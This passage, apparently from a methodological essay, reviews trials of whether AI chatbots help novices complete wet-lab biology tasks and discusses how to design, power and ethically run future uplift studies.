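These are access effects, because they compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished the core tasks. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the sign of the estimated effect would have changed.

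Cell culture shows the largest difference, with a p-value of 0.059. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a p-value nearly twice as large. Hong and colleagues also tested three other individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not adjust for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the four results were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about one time in five.

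The cell-culture result does reach statistical significance among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. But they attended after being randomly assigned to groups, and having AI could have affected their attendance. For example, if weaker participants found the AI frustrating and gave up, those who remained in the AI group would be stronger on average. Similar numbers missed the attendance requirement in each group (13 with AI and 12 without), which is reassuring, but the people who missed it may have differed between groups.

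Speed gives somewhat better evidence of a benefit. The AI group needed fewer attempts at cell culture and succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole period. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a positive trend.

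Results on the 21 steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so an early lead shows up at every later step. Under a more careful model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The probability of any benefit is about 86%.

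The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group actually did so (a raw ratio of 0.79). The estimate is higher because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the better results in cell culture and virus production raise the estimate for the whole sequence. That assumption is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory work in general, but less so if it helps with some tasks and misleads people on others, as may have happened with molecular cloning.

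The effect of applying a single ratio also depends on the task's unaided success rate. Multiplying that rate by 2.62 would raise it from 12% to 31% for virus production, but from 55% to an impossible 144% for cell culture.

The measured effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is just above the top of the wet-lab range, but this ratio measures correct answers, while the wet-lab ratio measures finished laboratory work. A novice who can get a correct answer from a model may still be unable to carry it out, and one who gets a wrong answer may not notice. Participants in both groups of the wet-lab trial named YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching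 someone do it.

### Low power and missed forecasts

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder for beginners than the pilot tests had suggested. Without AI, 18% succeeded at molecular cloning and 12% at virus production, whereas the team had assumed 58.5% and 42%.

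The unaided completion rate was only 6.6%, so the trial had little power to detect moderate effects. Doubling the odds of success would raise completion to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have detected this increase only 36% of the time. Tripling the odds would raise completion to about 17%, which the trial would have detected 73% of the time.

The trial still rules out a large absolute gain. The confidence interval for the core tasks ends at a gain of 6.9 percentage points, far below the 21.6 that the designers had assumed. In relative terms it rules out much less, since AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let a large share of beginners complete this work in eight weeks. But it could not have detected a rise from, say, 2% to 5%, which might matter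 to a government if many people were trying.

Forecasters had expected a much larger benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
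| 17 virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group is compatible with the result, given that the group had only 76 people, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group is too far from the result to be compatible with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between types of forecaster are noisy.

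The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. In a second survey of 65 of them, the median probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.2%, down from 0.3%. Almost half did not change their forecast. The forecasters expected a completion rate of about 7% in the AI group if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

The other public trial is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task, which took about three days, was to get bacteria to produce a particular protein.

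On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. A second attempt raised the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it reports for the two attempts add up to two.

Even the first-attempt results do not measure unaided performance, because experts helped participants who got stuck. If people without AI got stuck more often and so got more help, the measured gap between the groups would be smaller than the true one. The help also makes it hard to tell how difficult the task is for a beginner.

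Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the study as a way to learn how to run such trials, and their observations are more useful than the success rates. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

### What the draw did not decide

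Hong and colleagues' trial randomised who could use AI, but not how much they used it, which tasks they worked on or which model they chose. Comparisons based on any of these therefore have the same weaknesses as a non-randomised study.

Over the eight weeks, participants' total AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure AI use). The average was 23 prompts a day. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

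Two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without using the models, so 75 of the 77 (97%) had at least some use. In the internet group, 4 of the 76 (5%) admitted to occasional AI use, a small amount of contamination. Dividing the access effect on cell culture by the difference in use gives

13.6 ÷ (0.97 − 0.05) ≈ 15 points

as the effect of using AI at all, with a margin of error that still includes zero. It says nothing about whether heavy use helps more than light use, because nobody assigned the amount.

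Participants also chose what to work on. They could attempt several tasks at once, but some tasks opened later than others, and they had to make progress in cell culture before starting virus production. Comparing all 77 people in one group with all 76 in the other still gives a fair estimate of how access affected success at virus production. But that effect could come from AI's help with virus production itself, from its help in reaching the task sooner, or from how people chose to use their time.

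Looking only at people who reached the later task would make matters worse. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people reach a second task without AI, and 40% of them succeed at it. With AI, another 20 weaker people also reach it, and only 10% of them succeed. If AI gives no help with the second task, the success rates among those who attempt it are

without AI: 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

with AI: (20 + 2) ÷ 70 ≈ 31%

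AI appears to make people worse at the second task only because it let more of them try it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on individual tasks from the effects of task choice, prerequisites and timing.

Participants gained access to newer models during the trial: GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Cell culture was mostly finished by then. Half of the AI group had succeeded at it within about a month of starting, before GPT-5 was available, so the cell culture result mainly reflects the older models.

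A researcher could try to estimate the new model's effect by taking the change in the AI group's rate of progress after 7 August and subtracting the change in the internet group's, but the estimate would be unreliable. Although the draw made the groups similar at the start, by August the people with AI had also had six weeks of practice in using it, so an increase in its benefit could come from the new model or from the practice. The people still working on a given task would also differ between the groups, because more of the AI group had already moved on from cell culture. And with so few completions overall, only a very large improvement would be detectable in two weeks of data.

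### Does using AI more lead to success?

Two sources compare novices who used AI more with those who used it less, and their results seem to conflict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI use and success at cell culture.

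The two findings may not conflict. AISI's summary does not report how many people took part, how much more successful the heavier users were, or how the institute measured interaction. Hong and colleagues' estimate is positive but very imprecise. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For someone with the AI group's average success rate of 69%, that corresponds to a rate of about 75%, with an interval from 61% to 86%. Hong and colleagues' statement that people who used the models more "did not perform better" is therefore too strong, because they failed to detect a link but did not rule out a substantial one.

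Even a precise association would not show the effect of AI use, because heavy and light users differ in other ways, just as users and non-users do. Keen people may ask more questions and do better work, which would make a useless tool look helpful. Struggling people may also ask more, which would hide a real benefit. Both studies probably included both kinds of people, in unknown proportions.

Success can also affect how much people use the AI. People who make progress have new questions about the next stage. Those who give up early stop asking, and those who finish quickly may stop too. Counting interactions over a whole experiment mixes use that helped people succeed with use that followed from their success.

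Hong and colleagues' trial provides direct evidence that people's abilities mattered. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, and this association was stronger than the one with AI use. Adjusting for such scores would help a little, but a reasoning test does not measure patience or whether an experiment has just gone wrong. The participants also took the test at the end of the study, and 26 of them did not take it.

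AISI has also published a comparison in which non-experts who used AI to write laboratory plans for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as a control group with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The size of this effect is hard to judge without the success rates, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 50% to 82%. AISI checked some plans in a wet lab to validate its scoring, but the non-experts were asked only to write plans.

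### Bad advice or lack of skill

Completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial may have been low because laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that no chatbot can supply, or because the chatbots of mid-2025 gave bad advice. To find out, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went through the conversations and laboratory notebooks. They published the results in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

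One reanalysis covered a molecular cloning task in which participants made some choices on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. This suggested that most of the failures happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made workable choices in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%).

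Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift. That seems right, but it is unclear how much of it they explain, because the 29 people were not randomly selected. These people may have been the most careful members of the group, and so also better at lab work.

If better advice had led the other 31 people who requested materials to make the right choices too, and they had been as skilled as the first 29, about 13 more would have succeeded. The AI group's success rate would have risen from 16% to about 32%. If they had been half as likely as the first 29 to succeed at the bench, the rate would have risen to about 24%. Both rates are higher than the 18% for people who used the internet alone. This is only an illustration, since perfect advice about one step does not guarantee good advice about the next.

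Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. Both changes should help novices in particular, who may not spot a mistake or know what to ask. These are good reasons to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they concern the models' answers. Nobody has yet measured how much better a beginner at the bench would do with a 2026 model.

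### The materials-science paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to be a study of a staggered rollout in a real laboratory. He claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists, with teams gaining access on different dates in a random order. Such a design would have avoided many of the problems described in earlier sections, because neither managers nor scientists would have chosen the dates.

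In May 2025, after a confidential internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and no confidence in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper's withdrawal from the public server where it was posted and from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had publicly praised the paper, said they had no confidence in it either. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy law and its own policy.

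None of the paper's results should therefore count as evidence of the size of AI's effect or of which scientists gained most. People who read or cited the paper before May 2025 may still remember its figures, and a literature review that includes those figures needs correcting.

The statistical checks described earlier do not protect against this kind of problem. Pre-trend tests and better estimators for staggered rollouts take the records as given, and data of unknown origin can pass every test. Readers need to know where the records came from and whether anyone else can examine them. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, registered their trial's main outcome before participants began work, had an independent statistician carry out the draw, and published their analysis code. Rodriguez and colleagues could then go back to the notebooks and correct part of the original account.

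Even with sound data, a study like the one Toner-Rodgers described would not have measured how much AI helps novices. Its participants were supposedly professional scientists at a company that develops materials, and many of them would already have had the laboratory skills that beginners lack.

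## Designing a study of hazardous laboratory work

A new study of novices in the laboratory could be another randomised trial or use a rollout that would happen anyway. Rollout methods suited customer support because thousands of agents did the same job, each finished about two chats an hour, and a bad chat did little harm. A laboratory course might have 30 trainees, who each spend weeks on a difficult task and finish it once or not at all.

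### Tasks that people complete once

Difference-in-differences begins by subtracting an earlier score. On a task that no novice has ever done, everyone's earlier score is zero, so the estimate becomes

(later score with access − 0) − (later score without access − 0)

This is only the difference between people with the assistant and people without it, and it includes all the selection bias that the method is supposed to remove. Waiting until some trainees have succeeded before giving access creates a different problem. Those trainees already know how to do the task, so a second success is little evidence of the assistant's effect, and those who have not yet succeeded are the slower learners.

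A study of hazardous laboratory work can use harmless tasks that people can repeat with varying success, such as measuring small volumes accurately. Each trainee does one version of a task before getting AI access and another afterwards. The versions may not be equally hard, so half the trainees at each site should do them in the opposite order. If scores on one version are 8 points lower because it is harder, the site's average is then 4 points lower both before and after access, which leaves the change in the average unaffected.

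Repeated scores can also make the estimate more precise. If a trainee's two scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the change between them has variance

2σ²(1 − r)

If the correlation r between two scores with equal variance σ² is 0.7, the variance of their difference is 0.6σ², which is less than the variance of a single score. If r is 0.3, the variance of the difference is 1.4σ², so subtracting a weakly related score adds noise.

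Studying easily repeated skills has a drawback, because beginners can often learn them without help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than three-quarters of the people without AI passed the micropipetting task. If AI improved results on that task, this would be weak evidence that it helps with tasks most beginners fail.

### Progress through steps

On the hardest tasks, so few people succeed that a study needs a large sample. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If 6.6% of people would succeed unaided, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the rate rises to about 12%, and a randomised trial would need roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% would succeed unaided, the rate rises to 57%, and 130 people in each group would be enough.

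Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves little room for AI to help. That makes sense if AI turns near-certain failure into frequent success, but a moderate effect is harder to detect when the unaided success rate is close to zero.

Measuring the steps within a task is a good compromise. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. For example, supervisors could give every trainee a sound sample at the start of each segment. Everyone would then attempt every segment, so the study would not have to compare the many people who reached a late stage with AI help to the few who reached it without. The disadvantage is that a trainee who receives a sound sample no longer has to judge whether her own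 was good enough.

The success rates for separate steps are not enough to calculate the completion rate, which also depends on whether the same people pass each step. Suppose a task has five steps and AI raises the success rate at each from 60% to 70%. If success at each step is independent, the completion rate rises from 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. If the same people pass every step, it rises from 60% to 70%. Some trainees should therefore attempt the whole task without receiving fresh samples between steps, to show which case is closer to the truth.

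Researchers also need to set suitable pass marks. Hong and colleagues added an easier pipetting standard on the second day of their trial because so few people were meeting the original one. They also lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial but before anyone knew which participants had used AI. They suggest larger pilots, or longer studies that give people more time to finish.

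### Harmless tasks as stand-ins

A study of uplift should not ask beginners to do anything dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their requirements for a task. It must not use hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should produce any. The task should also represent what a plausible attacker would do and use similar equipment.

These two requirements conflict. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so nobody had to buy supplies or set up a workspace. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, and the molecular cloning was simpler than it usually is in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project on their own.

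A harmless stand-in task is useful if AI helps with it about as much as with the dangerous task, even if the two are not equally hard. A model may answer questions about the harmless task freely but refuse or answer badly when the task is dangerous, in which case the study would overstate the risk. The study could also understate the risk, because the trial left out planning and finding supplies, where a chatbot may help most.

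Using several harmless tasks provides a partial check. If AI adds between 4 and 6 points on each of five quite different tasks, a similar effect on a sixth is more plausible. The estimates in Hong and colleagues' trial varied much more than that, although chance could explain much of the spread.

### When developers vet who gets access

AI companies now restrict some biological uses of their models and make exceptions for people they have checked, so different people gain access to the least restricted tools on different dates. But the checks favour competent people. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended work. Anthropic judges applications to its AI for Science programme, which provides free credits,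 partly on the team's credentials in its subject and in AI.

Comparing approved laboratories with rejected ones would therefore be misleading. Recent changes at a laboratory could bias the comparison, as well as fixed differences between the two groups. For example, a laboratory may apply because it has just hired an experienced biosafety officer or won a large grant, either of which could improve its trainees' results.

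A better study would compare laboratories that all passed the checks but waited different lengths of time for a decision. The laboratories still waiting would make a good comparison group if the wait depended mainly on how busy the reviewers were, but not if well-run laboratories got faster decisions because they submitted better paperwork. A developer could make such studies possible by recording when it received and decided each application, and what caused any delay.

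Few of the people who get access this way are novices. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, a principal investigator (the head of a research group) must pass verification and can then add other members of the laboratory. A new student could gain access on a date unrelated to her ability, but only if the investigator added everyone at once. OpenAI also gives universities access to its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, one laboratory at a time. It extended access to vetted developers and US government partners in May 2026 (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*) and invited academic laboratories to apply in October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

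The tools available to people without vetted access are changing too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Such a change could shrink the benefit of vetted access even if the vetted tool stayed the same.

OpenAI used a lottery when it offered free ChatGPT access to academic researchers in July 2026. It received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced a draw among eligible applicants for the first 10,000. Comparing winners with losers would avoid the problem of competence, but these were established researchers in many fields who could also pay for ChatGPT themselves. The losers could also try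 again when applications reopened on 23 November. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 grants for that round on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours keen and well-organised applicants.

### Successive intakes at teaching laboratories

Teaching laboratories are a better source of novices. They run the same course repeatedly, so researchers can compare one intake with the next at the same site instead of measuring the same person twice. If everyone takes the test in the same week of the course, they have equal experience, so the shape of the learning curve does not affect the comparison.

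Suppose two sites each train four intakes of 30 people. Site A introduces an AI assistant before its third intake, and site B never does. The expected pass rates on a harmless task are:

| | Intake 1 | Intake 2 | Intake 3 | Intake 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 50% | 52% | 66% (with AI) | 68% (with AI) |
| Site B | 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% |

Site A's average rises from 51% to 67%, and site B's from 41% to 45%. The expected estimate is

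(67 − 51) − (45 − 41) = 12 points

The variance of each pass rate is p(1 − p) ÷ 30, and each of the eight rates has a weight of one-half in the estimate. The standard error is therefore

√( ¼ × Σ p(1 − p) ÷ 30 ) = √( ¼ × 1.92 ÷ 30 ) ≈ 0.126

or 12.6 points. If the estimate came out at exactly 12 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to +37. The study would detect a true effect of 12 points only about 16% of the time.

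A trial that randomly gave AI to half of the same 240 people would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. It would compare two averages of 120 people each, whereas the rollout study combines four averages of 60. The rollout study's total variance is about four times as large because it has twice as many averages, each with twice the variance. It would need about 920 trainees to match the trial's precision.

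The two sites showed the same rate of improvement before access, but one could have been improving much faster than the other without the test for different trends detecting it. The test compares changes between single intakes of 30, so its standard error is 18 points.

Researchers must also check that the intakes are comparable. If site A advertises its new assistant, stronger applicants may enrol. An entry test taken before anyone has access would reveal some of this difference. Earlier intakes may also pass on notes they wrote with AI, which could help later trainees who don't have it. Trainees at site B may also use public chatbots.

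### When there are only a few sites

The standard error of 12.6 points allows only for chance differences between trainees. Whole intakes can also do better or worse because of a new instructor, a broken incubator or a bad batch of supplies. If such shocks are independent and move each intake's pass rate by 5 points in a typical case (one standard deviation), the standard error rises to

√( 12.6² + 2 × 5² ) ≈ 14.5 points

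Training more people at the same two sites reduces only the first part. Even with unlimited trainees, the standard error would be 7.1 points, still larger than in a 240-person trial. A trial that randomises people within each intake avoids this problem because both groups experience the same shocks.

With only one site that has AI access and one that doesn't, the researcher cannot tell how much of the difference between their changes is due to AI and how much to such shocks. Ordinary software will still report a standard error, but it leaves out these shocks because it treats the trainees as independent. If the courses have years of past records, the researcher can repeat the calculation as if access had begun at various earlier dates. If those dates often produce estimates of 12 points or more, the real estimate is weak evidence of a benefit.

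When there are more sites, a cautious method is to calculate one change for each site and treat each change as a single observation. Suppose three sites get the assistant and three do not, and each trains 60 people before the start date and 60 after, for a total of 720 people. With pass rates near 50%, sampling noise alone gives the difference in average change between the two groups of sites a standard error of about 7.5 points. Because the researcher has only six changes from which to judge how much sites vary, the correct multiplier is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96, which makes the margin of error 21 points instead of 15.

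Another option is a permutation test, which calculates how often a result at least as large would arise if access were reassigned among the sites. If one site in ten gets the assistant and improves more than all the others, the p-value is 1 in 10, the lowest possible however many trainees each site has. The test also assumes that each site was equally likely to get access, which is doubtful if a manager chose the site.

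### Supervision, consent and publication

Supervision is necessary for safety, but it can affect the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend observing participants at all times, both to protect them and to collect data. Supervisors should be free to stop anything dangerous and should record every intervention. Researchers should not count a task as unaided if a supervisor corrected the work. If AI reduces the number of corrections, a pass rate alone would not show that benefit.

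Assessors may also mark work more generously when they know the trainee had AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from different groups before other staff assessed them. A course with one intake at a time cannot easily do this, so it should rely on instrument measurements and have outsiders mark any written records with the dates hidden.

Both published wet-lab studies went through ethics review and obtained participants' written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law does not require it. In a teaching laboratory, students may also feel unable to refuse a study run by the people who grade them. An ethics board would probably want somebody else to ask for consent and assurance that refusing could not affect a student's marks. Refusals could still bias the results if weaker students at the site with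 AI were more reluctant to share their scores.

Some findings may be too dangerous to publish. Results for separate steps are particularly risky because they show where beginners get stuck and which kinds of help get them past it. In the study by Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. A stricter arrangement would exclude funders from the decision to publish.

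McCaslin and colleagues recommend that AI companies remove sensitive details from the public versions of their reports on chemical and biological tests, give those details to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same arrangement would suit a laboratory study. Readers would learn the overall estimate, its margin of error and how the sites got access, and the independent body would have examined the rest.

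### Randomising the order of access

If a group of laboratories has already decided to introduce an assistant, it can still decide the order by lottery. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and the sites switch to it one after another in a random order. With four sites and five intakes, the schedule would be:

| | Intake 1 | Intake 2 | Intake 3 | Intake 4 | Intake 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
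| First site drawn | no | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Second site | no | no | AI | AI | AI |
| Third site | no | no | no | AI | AI |
| Fourth site | no | no | no | no | AI |

Because the lottery sets the start dates, they do not depend on which site has the best trainees or is about to improve. Laboratories may also find the plan easier to accept, since all of them eventually get the tool and a small team can train one site at a time. With four sites there are 24 possible orders, so the lowest p-value a one-sided permutation test can give is 1 in 24, or about 4%, compared with 1 in 6 for three sites.

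Randomising the order improves precision only slightly. With 12 trainees in each intake, this schedule also involves 240 people. If the effect is constant and pass rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 11.8 percentage points before accounting for any site-level shocks, compared with 6.5 for a trial that randomises individuals. Sites still differ, and the share of people with access rises over time, so the analysis has to adjust for both site and date.

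The schedule is also slow. Five eight-week courses take 40 weeks, during which the supplier may replace the model several times. The study would then estimate the average effect of several models.

Randomising individuals within each site is usually better if trainees can work separately. Randomising whole sites is safer if trainees share a bench and a supervisor, because they will probably share answers.

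### A trial that keeps recruiting

A researcher at METR who helped run the Active Site trial proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, and more often later. If governments needed constant evidence, a trial could keep recruiting participants as new models come out and randomly assign each one to the latest models or to the internet alone. This would handle changing models much better than a stepped-wedge trial, because the current model would always have a comparison group.

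It is hard to recruit enough people before the model changes. Suppose a trial enrols 20 people a month and a new model arrives every three months. For each model, the trial could compare 30 people with AI and 30 without. The standard error of the difference would be about 13 points if success rates were near 50%. That is no more precise than the two-site rollout, although it avoids the bias from how sites got access. Reaching a standard error of 6.5 points for one model would take a year.

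Researchers could reuse earlier participants who worked without AI. With 120 of them and 30 people using the latest model, the standard error falls to about 10 percentage points. But the two groups would have taken part on different dates, without random assignment between them, so they could differ in more than their use of AI. It would be safer to report both this comparison and the randomised one.

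Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR's researcher compares this cost with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, but considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for existing participants is cheap. Adding beginners costs more because each one needs bench space and supervision.

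If the courses were going to run anyway, a rollout study could cost less than a trial of equal precision. But it needs almost four times as many people, so it would be cheaper only if measuring each trainee cost less than about $3,200. That figure is rough because it spreads the trial's fixed costs evenly over its participants. Even with equal precision, the two results would not be equally believable.

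Neither approach is fast enough for a typical product launch, because AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR's researcher argues that twice-yearly trials could check the quicker tests that companies run on each model, provided a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. That condition fails when a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because it cannot take them back.

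### What a null result can support

A result that is not statistically significant may rule out a worrying effect or be almost uninformative, depending on its confidence interval. Suppose a government would require stronger safeguards if AI added 15 points to novices' success rate. If the estimated effect were zero, the interval would run from about −13 to +13 points in a 240-person trial, which excludes 15, but from −25 to +25 in the two-site rollout. The rollout's interval would exclude 15 only if AI appeared to lower the success rate by about 10 points or more.

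Many of the null results so far come from very small studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, a 2024 trial with 30 experts and a 2025 wet-lab study by Anthropic with eight people, none of which found significant uplift. In a study with four people in each group, even a one-sided test would be significant at the 5% level only if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed.

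An imprecise result should still change an official's view a little. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant adds 20 points and an 80% chance that it adds nothing. If the estimate from the two-site rollout is 12 points, the chance of a 20-point effect rises only to about 24%, because random variation could easily produce that estimate in either case. If the estimate is zero, the chance falls to about 7%. An estimate of zero from a 240-person trial would reduce it to 0.2%. These figures assume no bias, and the rollout may be biased, so it should change her view by less.

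Researchers disagree about how much weight to give statistical tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for formal tests to make sense, and favour detailed description of where and how AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting an effect then requires about 70% more participants. Description can show why a model failed to help, but a government cannot use it to determine whether the effect is 2 points or 20. The stricter threshold reduces false positives, but missing a real effect may be the worse mistake in a decision about safety. A government should therefore not treat failure to reach 0.005 as evidence that a model is safe.

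It would help to decide in advance what each result would mean. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which test results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. A laboratory study could similarly set the largest acceptable uplift before the first participants enrol. If the interval estimate of uplift included both zero and that limit, the agreed response might be to keep existing safeguards and collect more data.

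Even a precise null result applies only to the people, tasks and models in the study. METR's researcher points out that participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outsiders may later build tools that make it more useful. Decisions about risk should therefore not rest on trials alone. Companies also need months to develop reliable safeguards, so they should start before a trial shows that they need them.
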